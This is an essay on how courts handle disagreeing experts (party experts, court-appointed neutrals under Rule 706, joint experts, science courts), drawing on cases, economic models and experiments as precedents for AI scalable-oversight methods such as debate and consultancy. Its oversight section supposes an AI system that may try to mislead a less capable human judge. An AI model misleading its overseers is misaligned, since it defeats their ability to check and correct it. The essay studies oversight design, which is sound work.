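# Court-Appointed Experts, Concurrent Evidence and Science Courts as Precedents for AI Oversight

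## The problem of a lay tribunal whose experts disagree

Courts often have to decide questions of medicine, engineering or science that their judges and juries do not understand. In common-law countries such as England, Australia and the United States, the tribunal (the judge, jury or panel that decides the facts of a dispute) hears from expert witnesses, who may give opinions as well as report what they observed. Usually each side chooses and pays its own experts. When these party experts contradict each other, the tribunal has to choose between them without the training to tell which one is right. Lawyers and scientists have proposed several other arrangements: neutral experts whom the court appoints, opposing experts who testify together, special masters who make findings for the court, and a "science court" in which scientists argue before other scientists. Researchers in AI safety now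 face the related problem of how a person can check the answers of an AI system that knows more than they do. In one of their main proposals, two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides between them.

Courts have long faced this problem. Diamond and Lempert's *Introduction* to a collection on science and the legal system traces courts' requests for scientific help back to 1299, when physicians and surgeons in London advised a court on the medical value of wolf's flesh. In *Folkes v. Chadd*, a dispute over whether an embankment or natural forces had ruined an English harbour, prestigious engineers testified for each side at the third trial, in 1783. The court had to decide the case, although scientists still cannot say which side was right.

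### Wells v. Ortho

*Wells by Maihafer v. Ortho Pharmaceutical*, tried in Georgia in 1985, illustrates the problem because the judge wrote down how he chose between the experts. Mary Maihafer had used Ortho's spermicidal jelly before and after conceiving, and in July 1981 she gave birth to a daughter, Katie Wells, who had no left arm, a malformed right hand and a cleft lip. The family sued, arguing that the jelly had caused the defects and that the company should have warned of the risk. Both sides agreed to do without a jury, so Judge Marvin Shoob (1985) had to find the facts himself after two weeks of evidence.

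The family's main expert was Bruce Buehler, a professor of paediatrics who studied the effects of drugs on the developing fetus and who had examined the child. He explained that genetic faults tend to produce symmetrical defects, while drugs and other outside causes tend to produce lopsided ones. The complete smoothness of the child's left shoulder suggested to him that something had cut off the blood supply to the budding limb. He considered and rejected other causes, including diabetes and a constricting band of tissue in the womb, and concluded that the spermicide was the most likely cause, citing several studies that hinted at a link. The company's experts denied any link, and experts on each side claimed a "reasonable degree of medical certainty".

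Shoob read daily transcripts and spent a weekend on the studies, which in his view did not show conclusively whether the spermicide had caused the injuries. He therefore assessed the witnesses by their training, the consistency of their reasoning, their demeanour and tone, and, "perhaps most important", the motives and biases that might have shaped their opinions. Buehler impressed him, partly because he declined to blame the spermicide for the cleft lip, where he felt he had too little data. The company's experts did not impress him. According to *Expert Evidence*, by the law professor Samuel Gross (1991), Paul Stolley, a distinguished epidemiologist (a specialist in how diseases occur across populations), lost credibility because he sounded less certain under cross-examination than before it, and Robert Brent because he sounded too certain throughout.

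The family won $5.1 million. The federal appeals court upheld the finding against Ortho but reduced the award to a little over $4.7 million (Vance, 1986).

Gross thinks Shoob's opinion is admirably crafted but its result "absolutely wrong". Babies whose mothers used spermicides were no more likely to have birth defects than other babies, and a US Food and Drug Administration panel had concluded in 1983 that manufacturers need not warn of any such risk. The experts who persuaded Shoob included four pharmacists and a specialist in birth defects, but no epidemiologist. A legal treatise on scientific evidence judges him less harshly, noting that the epidemiological evidence was limited at the time. Schachtman Law's *Wells v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp. Reconsidered* quotes the treatise and disagrees with it. Gross accepts that the spermicide could in theory have caused the injuries, since a small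 increase in risk is very hard to detect.

Shoob's method matters more here than the size of his error. He considered how confident the experts seemed and whether they showed hints of bias, but these would have looked the same to him whether or not spermicides cause birth defects.

Juries routinely hear from opposing experts. Gross collected reports of 529 civil jury trials in California in 1985 and 1986 and found that experts testified in 86% of them. In 57% of all the trials, opposing experts came from the same general field.

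### Two complaints: ignorance and partisanship

Learned Hand, later a celebrated federal judge, gave the classic statement of the problem in a 1901 *Harvard Law Review* article. A jury, he wrote, must choose between two statements "each founded upon an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own", yet the court needs an expert because jurors are "incompetent for such a task". Saks (2023), in *Expert Evidence*, calls this the "expert dilemma" and adds that relying on the witnesses' credibility, as Shoob would, "is more of an illusion than a solution". Hand thought that only people with the relevant specialised experience could competently test the experts' claims. He also noted that the partisan expert witness was a fairly recent invention. Earlier courts had picked jurors who knew the relevant trade, or had called in skilled people to advise the court, which was free to reject their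 advice.

John Henry Wigmore, dean of Northwestern University's law school and the leading American authority on evidence, had a different complaint. In 1924 two young men, Richard Loeb and Nathan Leopold, admitted murdering a 14-year-old boy in Chicago, and psychiatrists testified at their sentencing hearing. The defence's experts described Leopold as a "paranoid psychopathic personality" and Loeb as mentally abnormal, while the prosecution's experts found no mental disease in either. In an editorial on the case, which *John H. Wigmore on the Abolition of Partisan Experts* (2015) reprints in full, Wigmore rejected the usual explanation, money. Both sides had paid the same fee, and he considered the defence's psychiatrists beyond suspicion. Yet they had called the defendants "Dickie" and "Babe" on the stand, which suited the defence's picture of them as childlike.

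Wigmore blamed the rule that each party summons its own witnesses. An expert will drift towards one side, partly without noticing, after spending long hours on its case, talking only to its lawyers and then having to defend a committed position against hostile questions. He proposed that the court summon every expert, including any whom a party suggested, and that the state pay them. Gosline, a psychiatrist who knew the defence's experts, replied that the nicknames were innocent and that the real division was between older and newer schools of psychiatry. If he was right, the experts would have disagreed whoever had summoned them.

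Later evidence gives Wigmore considerable support on the narrower point that the hiring side gets the testimony it wants. In *Experts in the Courthouse* (2005), Lewis Kaplan, a federal trial judge in New York, reports a survey in which both judges and lawyers said the most frequent problem with expert testimony was that experts abandon objectivity and argue for the side that hired them. In another survey, 84% of lawyers said that how adamantly an expert supported their position was important in choosing one. Kaplan also describes a radiologist who attributed 1,807 claimants' conditions to asbestos alone and later, in litigation over silica dust, found signs of silicosis in the same people. Psychologists call the tendency to reach opinions that favour the hiring side "adversarial allegiance".

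Completely solving Wigmore's problem would not solve Hand's, because two honest, independent experts can still disagree, leaving the tribunal as badly placed as before. Hearing only one expert removes the contradiction, but the tribunal may then fall into deference, which means deciding as the expert advises without independently assessing the reasons.

### How expert evidence reaches the tribunal

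Much of the trouble comes from how lawyers select and prepare experts before trial. Gross compares an expert with an eyewitness to a car crash. Only people who were there can be eyewitnesses, either side can compel them to testify, and neither may pay them more than a nominal fee. An expert needs no previous connection with the case, so a lawyer can approach several, hire the one whose opinion and manner suit the client, pay that expert well, and decide which facts and questions the expert will address.

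In an American federal court, the retained expert then normally writes a report, which goes to the other side, and answers the opposing lawyer's questions under oath at a deposition before trial. At trial, the lawyer who called the expert draws out the opinion by direct examination. The opposing lawyer cross-examines, trying to expose gaps, overstatement or bias, and may call an expert in reply. A jury gives its verdict without reasons, so Gross could not have criticized a jury's reasoning in detail as he did Shoob's.

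The judge can also exclude an expert. For much of the twentieth century, many American courts followed *Frye v. United States* (1923), a case about an early lie detector, and admitted evidence from a technique only if the relevant field generally accepted it. The result depended heavily on whom the judge counted as part of the field. Saks gives the example of "voiceprints", a method of identifying speakers from recordings. Judges always admitted the evidence when they consulted only practising voiceprint examiners, and always excluded it when they also heard from acoustical engineers, linguists and statisticians.

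Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993) replaced that test in the federal courts. Before a jury hears scientific testimony, the trial judge must decide whether it is relevant and rests on reliable methods. The judge may consider whether anyone has tested the theory, whether it has passed peer review, how often the technique produces errors, and whether other scientists accept it.

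*Daubert* requires judges to screen out bad science, but like jurors, they must then assess experts who know more than they do. When the case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges described themselves as "certainly no match for any of the witnesses whose testimony we are reviewing". *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* quotes this remark to show that judges share the jurors' predicament. Screening also doesn't settle disagreements between experts who both use respectable methods, since both can testify.

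### Five procedures

The main procedures differ in who controls each stage of the contest.

| Procedure | Who picks the expert | Who asks the questions | Who decides | What the tribunal sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party experts under cross-examination | Each side picks and pays its own | Each side's lawyers in turn | Judge or jury | Opposed opinions, usually at different points in the trial, each under hostile questioning |
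| Court-appointed expert | The court, sometimes from names the parties suggest | Both sides' lawyers and the judge | Judge or jury | An opinion that neither side has bought, often beside those of party experts |
| Concurrent evidence ("hot tubbing") | Usually each side | The judge, the lawyers and the experts themselves | Usually a judge without a jury | Opposing experts answering the same question together, often after a joint statement of what they agree on and dispute |
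| Special master | The court picks the master; the parties may bring experts before the master | The master and the lawyers | The master makes findings, which the court usually reviews | The master's report and the parties' objections to it |
| Science court (a proposal) | Each side of the controversy puts forward scientists to argue for it | The opposing scientists and the scientist judges | Scientist judges from other fields, on disputed facts only | A public argument over specific factual claims |

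English and Australian judges can order a single joint expert, whom both sides instruct together. A judge may instead appoint a technical adviser, who explains the material without testifying.

### The same problem in overseeing AI

Developers train AI systems partly on people's judgements of their answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways that a person, or a weaker AI model the person trusts, can reliably judge a stronger system that may be mistaken or trying to mislead. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a predicament in which people want AI to extend their abilities where expert human judgement is scarce or unreliable, yet need human judgement to know whether the AI is reliable there. Hand's jurors faced the same problem with experts.

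In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a less capable judge picks the winner. Like a trial with party experts, debate rests on the hope that the side arguing for the truth will find it easier to persuade. Researchers compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system, the consultant, argues for an answer the experimenters assign and the judge may question it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant will be right in only 50% of cases.

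Open consultancy lets the system choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people ordinarily use AI. It also changes the score people can get by deferring to the system. Recchia and colleagues used questions that their model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, answered correctly 75% of the time. Anyone who always accepted the model's own answers would score about 75%, so an oversight method has to beat that figure to show that it helps people catch the model's mistakes.

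### Accuracy and its substitutes

That comparison is possible because Recchia and colleagues knew the correct answers, which researchers who study court procedure seldom do. To learn whether concurrent evidence, for example, produces more correct decisions than ordinary cross-examination, those researchers would need many disputes whose true answers someone had established independently of the trial. *Folkes v. Chadd* still has no such answer after more than two centuries. *Wells* comes closer to having one, but only because the dispute was over a general question about a product that scientists could keep studying. Most trials also depend on facts about one patient or one machine, which nobody will investigate again.

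So researchers instead ask judges, lawyers and experts whether they were satisfied with a procedure, record how long it took and what it cost, or check how often the tribunal agreed with an expert. These findings are useful, since courts have good reason to want trials that are cheaper and easier to follow, but a judge who feels well informed can still be wrong. Litigants can also regard a mistaken decision as fair. Nancy Gertner and Joseph Sanders, in an essay that Diamond and Lempert summarise, cite research suggesting that people regard a decision that affects them as fairer when they have had a chance to tell their story to whoever makes it.

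Agreement with an expert is the most misleading of these measures because it is easily mistaken for accuracy. For decades, fire investigators told courts that nearly two dozen signs indicated arson. As Saks recounts, tests eventually showed that the signs could not distinguish deliberate fires from accidental ones. If a study from those decades had scored juries by how often they agreed with the investigators, the juries that believed this testimony would have scored highest.

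## The case for leaving the contest to the parties' experts

Defenders of party experts and cross-examination argue that each side has good reason to look for every weakness in the other side's expert evidence, because it can lose money or liberty if that expert misleads the tribunal. A neutral official has no comparable stake. Even Gross, who wants to change the system, accepts that it gives the work of investigating a case to the people with the strongest reason to do it thoroughly. He suggests that the system's most important benefits may be political, because private control of the investigation limits the power of the courts.

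Leaving the contest to the parties' experts also means that no one has to decide before the trial which expert speaks for the field. If a court had appointed an official fire expert in the decades when investigators relied on false signs of arson, that expert would probably have repeated the same mistakes with the court's endorsement. An opposing party would at least have had a reason to look for someone who doubted the signs.

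Lawyers can cross-examine experts more widely than ordinary witnesses. They may ask about an expert's training, observations and conclusions, and about studies the expert never consulted. The other side's expert can then criticise the opinion directly. Justice Blackmun relied on this in *Daubert*, where he called vigorous cross-examination and contrary evidence "traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence".

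The prospect of attack may also discipline experts before trial. The historian Morgan Kousser, who has testified as an expert, argued that his lawyers had reason to show him unfavourable evidence because the other side would be looking for it. *Social Science and Litigation, Part IV*, a post on a Harvard blog, describes this argument and gives a reason to doubt it: Kousser acknowledged that lawyers had done most of the culling of his primary sources.

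### Why opposed parties may bring out the facts

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1985) worked out when this kind of competition reveals all the relevant information. In their model, the parties know the facts and can prove them, and they can withhold facts but not fake them.

Suppose a pipe has burst in a factory and a tribunal must decide how much a chemical supplier owes the factory's owner. On the undisputed evidence, the right award is $100,000. Beyond that evidence, a laboratory test shows that the supplier's chemical corroded the pipe, which should add $60,000, and a maintenance record shows that the owner ignored a warning, which should subtract $40,000. A tribunal that knew both facts would award $120,000.

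Now suppose the tribunal is naive. It considers the facts it sees and never wonders what someone might be hiding. If only the owner's expert testifies, the expert reveals the test but not the record, and the tribunal awards $160,000. If only the supplier's expert testifies, the tribunal sees the record but not the test and awards $60,000. When both testify, the owner gains $60,000 by revealing the test and the supplier saves $40,000 by revealing the record, so the tribunal sees both and awards the correct $120,000.

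The reasoning extends to any number of facts. When the tribunal is about to award too much, the supplier gains by proving facts that would reduce the award, and when it is about to award too little, the owner gains by proving facts that would raise it. One side always has the motive and the means to correct a mistaken award, so none will stand. The tribunal does not need to suspect the parties or know in advance which facts to ask for, which makes the result attractive to defenders of lay juries.

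A more sophisticated tribunal could reach the right figure after hearing from only one party. Suppose it hears from the owner, and knows that a maintenance record exists and that the record justifies a deduction of $0, $20,000 or $40,000, each equally likely. An owner whose record justifies no deduction will produce it, since the tribunal would otherwise deduct the average, $20,000. The tribunal can then infer that a silent owner has one of the two worse records, which justify an average deduction of $30,000, so an owner with the $20,000 record will produce it too. Only an owner with the worst record will stay silent, and the tribunal can infer what that record contains. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows how cheap one model is to own, where a wary customer would ask why the chart features that model.

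Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition alone is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision maker. The parties' interests must also be sufficiently opposed. Two companies that blame each other for an accident, for instance, might both keep quiet about a defect their products share.

### When the tribunal cannot check a claim

The argument depends most heavily on the tribunal's ability to judge proof. Suppose the supplier's expert says the chemical cannot corrode that metal and produces a rival test. If the tribunal cannot tell which laboratory did competent work, the owner's disclosure no longer corrects anything. The tribunal has two contradictory tests and faces Hand's problem again.

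Opposed interests can do harm when the listener cannot check the speaker's statements, which economists call "cheap talk". *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) contrasts Milgrom and Roberts's model with research on information that the speaker can manipulate. In the classic model of that kind, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, communication improves as the speaker's interests move closer to the listener's. The opposition between the parties, which guaranteed disclosure when facts could be proved, gives one of them a reason to mislead when facts cannot be proved.

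An experiment in *Trust me* (2022) gives some evidence of this. Sellers sent messages about the quality of their products to buyers who could not verify them. Sellers with low-quality products tended to lie more when they faced competition, even if they were averse to lying or prone to guilt. Buyers did not allow for this, and their beliefs and purchases were very similar with and without competition. Unlike these sellers, courtroom experts contradict each other about the same question, so the tribunal can at least tell that someone is wrong.

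*Wells* shows a subtler failure. According to Gross, Judge Shoob knew of the Food and Drug Administration panel's conclusion but discounted it, partly because one of Ortho's experts had advised the panel. So the relevant facts came out, much as Milgrom and Roberts would predict, but Shoob could not judge how much weight they deserved.

### Who will look for the evidence

Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already know the facts, but in most cases someone has to find them. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue that two partisans may do this better than one neutral investigator. Their central idea, as Beniers and colleagues explain it, is that when pay depends on the decision, conflicting pieces of evidence cancel each other out, so an investigator who finds both gains no more than one who finds nothing.

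Suppose, for example, that someone can make two separate searches, one for evidence supporting a claim and one for evidence against it. Each search costs $1,000 in effort and has a 40% chance of finding something. Evidence on only one side moves the decision toward that side. Evidence on both sides, or on neither, leaves things as they are. The court cannot observe effort or write a contract that pays for evidence, so it can only tie pay to the decision.

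A court that hires one investigator might offer a bonus whenever the evidence changes the status quo. An investigator who searches on one side has a 40% chance of earning it. Searching on both sides raises that chance to only 48%, because evidence found on both sides cancels out and leaves the status quo in place. The second search takes $1,000 of effort, so the bonus must be at least $12,500 to make it worthwhile. The court then expects to pay $6,000 for $2,000 worth of work. If each search had at least a 50% chance of success, the second search would not raise the investigator's chance of a bonus, and no bonus would be large enough.

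With two advocates, the court can reward each one only when the decision goes that advocate's way. An advocate who searches has a 24% chance of winning (a 40% chance of finding evidence, multiplied by a 60% chance that the opponent finds none), compared with no chance for one who does not search. A bonus of about $4,170 is enough to make each search worthwhile, so the court expects to pay $2,000 in total. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of this work, adds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

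Beniers and colleagues found that when the search for evidence takes time, keeping both sides at work costs more. Once one side has found evidence, the other can no longer win outright and may give up, even though its evidence would still balance the first side's. The decision maker can save money by letting one side search first and the other respond, but then the decision is slower or the search less complete.

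Party experts' pay does not depend on the verdict, so the model fits the parties and their lawyers better than the experts. The model also concerns how much evidence people will collect. In the version that Beniers and colleagues set out, agents cannot forge or conceal what they find, so it cannot show that partisans will describe their findings honestly.

### An experiment with an answer key

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, used questions with known answers to test what listeners learn from opposed experts. The participants were students at a large American public university, 324 of them according to *Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008), an earlier analysis of the same experiments. They answered mathematics problems from the SAT, an American university admissions test, choosing between two answers within 60 seconds. They gained 50 cents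 for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and could leave a problem blank.

A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenters picked two participants at random before each problem, showed them the correct answer and asked each to recommend one of the two answers to everyone else. One of these "experts" earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The other had the opposite incentives. With the usual 11 listeners, each expert could gain or lose up to $5.50. The listeners knew the experts were adversaries but not which one was on their side. New experts took over for each problem, so nobody could build a reputation.

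The experimenters then added other rules to this basic contest:

- In some groups, both experts faced a penalty of $15, $5 or $1 for recommending the wrong answer.
- In others, the experimenter checked the recommendations, either always or half the time, and silently replaced false ones with the correct answer. Some of these groups also fined experts $1 or $2 when a check caught them lying.
- In the reason-giving groups, each expert had three chances to give reasons and answer the other's, either free or at a cost of $1 each time. The listeners then read a transcript.

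Boudreau and McCubbins split the participants by SAT mathematics score and counted those with 680 or above as the more able group. They called a problem hard if fewer than half the control group solved it. The table shows their estimates of average earnings per problem, in cents. A few estimates exceed the 50-cent maximum because they come from a statistical model.

| Condition | Less able participants | More able participants | Easy problems | Hard problems |
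|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Competing experts only | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| $15 penalty for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| $5 penalty for lying | 34 | 34 | 50 | 34 |
| $1 penalty for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Always checked | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Always checked, $1 fine | 37 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
| Always checked, $2 fine | 38 | 37 | 55 | 53 |
| Checked half the time | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
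| Checked half the time, $1 fine | 20 | 16 | 35 | 43 |
| Checked half the time, $2 fine | 29 | 39 | 45 | 14 |
| Free exchange of reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Exchange of reasons at $1 each | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |

Competition alone did not raise earnings for less able participants, who earned 7 cents a problem with competing experts and 9 cents working alone. More able participants earned 19 cents with the experts. Adding penalties, checks or reasons raised earnings for both groups, and in all 11 of these conditions the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The difference between easy and hard problems remained significant in six of the 11.

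Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that courts should strengthen institutions such as perjury penalties and cross-examination before they consider replacing lay jurors with experts. In the earlier analysis, the $1 penalty raised listeners' chance of a correct answer by 51 percentage points over the control group, even though an expert could gain up to $5.50 by misleading everyone. The $15 penalty raised it by 56 points. Competition alone raised it by 14 points, with a margin of error that just included zero.

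These results support the defenders less than they first appear to. The penalties worked largely by making both experts tell the truth: the $15 penalty raised the chance of a truthful recommendation by 44 percentage points over plain competition, and the $1 penalty by 41. Listeners could then do well by deference, without judging between the experts at all. The experimenters could punish every lie because they had the answer key, which courts do not have. Boudreau and McCubbins treat cross-examination as a form of checking, but no cross-examiner can replace a false opinion with the correct one before the jury hears it. (Even when the experimenters did exactly that every time, some participants ignored the experts' advice. In informal conversations afterwards, people who had behaved oddly put it down to boredom, mistakes or curiosity.)

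The conditions in which the experts gave reasons come closest to a real contest between experts. In these groups, the expert on the listeners' side always recommended the correct answer and the opponent always recommended the wrong one. Overall, reasons raised the chance of a correct answer by about 44 percentage points over the control group. But on hard problems, listeners earned 12 cents when the experts gave reasons and 13 cents when they didn't. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that most listeners found the reasons too difficult to follow, or that the exchange turned into accusations of lying.

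Exchanging reasons made both more and less able participants better off, but the experiment also does not establish that it closed the gap between them. With a free exchange of reasons, more able participants still earned an estimated 7 cents more per problem, the same as in the control group. The difference was statistically significant only in the control group because the estimate for the reasons group was much less precise. Under the $15 penalty, by contrast, the estimated difference fell to 1 cent.

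When plain competition helped, it was mostly because the two experts agreed. Listeners who received two correct recommendations were 37 percentage points more likely to answer correctly, apparently because they assumed that adversaries who agreed must be telling the truth. That assumption was almost always right, since both experts lied on the same problem only twice. Trusting opposing experts when they agree is sensible, but it doesn't help a tribunal decide the questions on which they disagree.

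### How lawyers choose and prepare their experts

Boudreau and McCubbins chose their experts at random, which lawyers do not do. Gross's main objection to party experts is that the way lawyers choose and prepare them destroys much of the information they could otherwise give a tribunal.

If 5% of the specialists in a field hold a view that would help a client, a lawyer who consults 20 of them at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one who holds it. If the lawyer calls that expert and the other side calls one from the majority, the tribunal sees one specialist on each side and may reasonably conclude that the field is divided. Gross thinks this happened in *Wells*, where the trial produced a dispute between experts that did not exist among scientists.

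This also undermines Milgrom and Roberts's argument, which requires each side to know the facts that would help it. The opponent would gain by telling the tribunal about the 19 specialists who disagreed with the hired expert, but does not know about them. Under the federal rules that Gross described, one side could almost never obtain information from experts whom the other had consulted only informally. The opponent can still assert that most specialists disagree, but the hired expert can dispute that too.

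Lawyers also select for manner. Gross quotes one who liked his experts to be around 50, with some grey hair, a tweedy jacket and a pipe. In a 1967 survey in the Los Angeles area, more than three-quarters of the lawyers who responded said that something other than medical expertise, usually an impressive courtroom manner, often determined the choice of expert. Confidence and clarity might be useful signs of knowledge in experts picked at random, but when lawyers shop for those qualities, a confident witness may simply have been hired for sounding confident. By paying careful attention to demeanour, Shoob therefore rewarded a quality that lawyers select for.

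Many of these witnesses are experienced at testifying. In the California trials that Gross studied, the expert on the stand had testified in another such trial in the previous six months 42% of the time, while the lawyer asking the questions had tried one 21% of the time. Referral services advertised experts to lawyers. One advertisement showed a silver-haired man in a white coat and boxing gloves, and another service promised that its 1,150 medical specialists could double the value of a case.

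A lawyer can also hire experts to keep them from working for the other side, which is known as "parking". A San Francisco litigator told Gross that he had organised a conference of the leading national experts in a field primarily to stop any of them from working for his opponents. So competition between the parties sometimes gives them a reason to suppress evidence that it should bring out.

Experts also drift towards the client during preparation, as Wigmore described. They have longer to do so than eyewitnesses, who can only recall what happened, because experts can run new tests, choose which studies to consider and form new opinions. Lawyers can narrow the question too. Gross imagines a company accused of discrimination in both hiring and promotion, whose lawyers might give a statistician only the hiring data because they fear what the promotion records would show. The statistician could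 still testify with complete honesty. Gross quotes a lawyer's guide that advises against pressing an expert for a conclusion before the expert has become "an advocate of the client's cause".

Gross doubts that lying is the main problem, since a lawyer can usually find an expert who sincerely holds the helpful view. The penalties that worked well in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment would not affect a sincere witness. Lawyers' selection of experts would therefore remain a problem even if experts never developed adversarial allegiance after being hired.

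### Whether opposition makes jurors more discerning

Selection would matter less if cross-examination and opposing experts helped jurors recognise weak science. The psychologist Margaret Kovera and her colleagues have tested whether they do, using mock jurors. The researchers design the evidence themselves, so they know which version of a study is flawed and can see whether jurors notice.

In a 1999 experiment, Kovera, Bradley McAuliff and Kellye Hebert showed mock jurors a simulated trial about a hostile work environment, in which an expert described a psychological study. They varied the quality of the study and whether the cross-examining lawyer raised scientific criticisms of it. The criticisms did not make the jurors noticeably better at telling a sound study from a flawed one.

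Levett and Kovera (2008) then tested opposing experts, using a written trial transcript. They varied the quality of the research behind a defence expert's testimony. Some jurors read no reply, and others read testimony from an opposing expert, who in one version addressed the flaws in the research method. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony, whereas more discerning jurors would have lost trust mainly in the flawed research. Jurors who read the opposing testimony also returned more guilty verdicts, whether or not the original research was valid and whether or not the opposing expert had discussed its methods.

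This is a serious problem for the defenders and for *Daubert*'s reliance on contrary evidence as a safeguard. If any opposing expert lowers jurors' trust, a party facing sound evidence can weaken it without finding a real flaw. The party only needs to hire someone who disagrees, and such a person is easy to find because parties choose their own experts.

Defenders can reply that jurors need teaching as well as argument. *A Race to the Top* (2012), a chapter on forensic evidence, argues that the decision should stay with the jury because forensic scientists make mistakes, and that jurors can handle complex evidence if someone gives them a framework for evaluating it. Each side would compete to supply that framework along with its own interpretation of the evidence. The reply is plausible, but an opposing expert who explains what is wrong with a study already does some teaching, and in Levett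 and Kovera's experiment such an explanation did not make jurors more discerning. However, those jurors read a transcript, and a live trial gives lawyers and experts much longer to explain a flaw.

General scepticism can also improve verdicts when jurors would otherwise believe too much. An opposing expert who only made jurors doubt the old signs of arson would have prevented some wrongful convictions. In *Wells*, equal doubt about every expert would probably have led Shoob to the result Gross thinks correct, because the family had the burden of proving that the spermicide caused the injuries. But such doubt hurts whichever side needs an expert to prove its case, so a family with sound evidence of a dangerous product would have lost too.

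## The case for a neutral expert appointed by the court

A court that chooses its own expert takes the choice away from the lawyers. A lawyer who consults enough specialists can usually find one with an unusual view, but a court that picks a single specialist at random will seldom get one who holds that view. As Wigmore wanted, the court's expert also has no client and has not spent months working on one side's case.

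Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and a leading scholar of law and economics, argued in a 2002 price-fixing case that the judge and jurors may not understand a neutral expert perfectly, but they will know that the expert has "no axe to grind" and can take the testimony partly on faith (quoted in Sidak 2013, *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*). A tribunal that cannot assess the experts' reasons has to trust someone, and it may do better to trust a person whom neither side picked. Whether it does depends on how the court picks the expert and on whether most specialists in the field are right.

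### How Rule 706 works

*Rule 706* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, sets out the procedure for appointing experts in American federal courts. In *Court-Appointed Experts*, Cecil and Willging (1993) describe how judges used it. They worked for the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, and interviewed 68 judges who had appointed experts.

Either a party or the judge can propose an appointment. The judge may order the parties to explain why the court should not appoint an expert, and may ask them to nominate candidates. In practice, the judge proposed the appointment in 54 of 61 cases. The parties were seldom enthusiastic, but in 52 of 68 cases neither side opposed the appointment.

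A judge may appoint an expert the parties agree on or a different one, provided the expert consents. Of 66 court-appointed experts, judges chose 41 without any suggestions from the parties, and found 29 of those through personal or professional contacts. One judge asked his wife, who worked in the relevant field, to suggest candidates. Judges chose another 18 experts from lists that one or more of the parties supplied.

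The judge then tells the expert what to do, either in writing or at a conference that the parties can attend. One judge told a computer expert to explain the technology and not to decide the case. Another asked an expert whether a device infringed, which was the question before the court.

The expert must report any findings to the parties, and any party may depose the expert, although parties did so in only about a quarter of the cases. Three judges asked for a preliminary report and let the expert revise it after reading the reports of the parties' experts. This gave the judges one opinion that the parties' experts had not influenced and another that took account of their work.

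At trial, the judge or any party may call the appointed expert, and every party may cross-examine the expert. The parties can still call their own experts. About half of the appointed experts testified in court, and only about one in five of those testified before a jury. Cecil and Willging did not ask how rigorous the cross-examination was, but no judge gave them the impression that it was rigorous.

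The judge also sets the expert's fee. Public money covers it in criminal cases and in disputes over compensation for land that the government takes. In other civil cases, the parties pay in whatever shares the judge orders. Most judges split the fee between the parties and made the loser reimburse the winner, so a party could have to pay for testimony that caused it to lose.

Finally, the judge decides whether the jury will learn who appointed the expert. One judge thought jurors needed to know this to assess the expert's credibility, while another thought a judge's choice should not influence them. Jurors found out in six of the seven jury trials the judges described. In one of these, the side the expert favoured called the expert as a witness "with great flourish" and had the order of appointment read aloud. Some states give judges less freedom. According to FindLaw's *Massachusetts Guide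 to Evidence* (2025), nobody may tell a Massachusetts jury that the court appointed the expert. Under Tennessee Courts' *Rule 706*, judges generally may not choose their own experts on questions a jury will decide.

### England, Australia and Germany

Part 35 of England's Civil Procedure Rules, in force since 1999, lets a judge direct the parties to use a single joint expert on a particular issue. If they cannot agree on a person, the judge may choose from a list they prepare or decide on another way to select one. Each side may send the expert instructions, with a copy to the other side, and the two normally share the fee. The Australian state of New South Wales has similar rules, under which a party generally needs the court's permission to call any other expert on the same issue.

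An American court-appointed expert usually adds a third opinion to two that conflict. A single joint expert replaces the two sides' experts, which saves money and spares the tribunal conflicting opinions, but neither side then has its own witness who might expose a mistake. In *Daniels v. Walker* (2000), the English Court of Appeal held that a party with good reason to be dissatisfied with a joint report could still seek its own.

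In German civil cases the judge normally chooses the expert, so expert witnesses are usually neutral. German judges do not necessarily choose more systematically than American ones, however. Cecil and Willging cite a 1985 article by the legal historian John Langbein as evidence that German judges have also relied on recommendations from friends and colleagues.

### Why American judges rarely appoint anyone

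Cecil and Willging began by sending a one-page questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. Only 86, or 20%, had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706, and those 86 had made about 225 appointments in total. Just over half had appointed an expert once, and only four had done so in ten or more cases.

When asked whether appointed experts were likely to be helpful in certain types of cases, 87% of the 385 judges who answered said yes, and more than half of the judges who replied named patent cases. The researchers then asked 81 judges, including 18 who had never appointed an expert, why appointments were so rare, and allowed them to give more than one reason.

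| Reason for not appointing an expert | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Difficulty finding a suitable neutral expert | 14 |
| Difficulty arranging payment | 14 |
| Recognising the need too late | 13 |
| Unfamiliarity with the procedure | 11 |

The most common reason partly depends on where judges set the threshold for appointing an expert. They told Cecil and Willging that conflicts over scientific or technical evidence were very common, but most thought an appointment was for cases where the parties' experts had failed completely. One said he would need "a complete divergence" between the experts in a technically complex field, since experts often differ, "but not in a crazy way".

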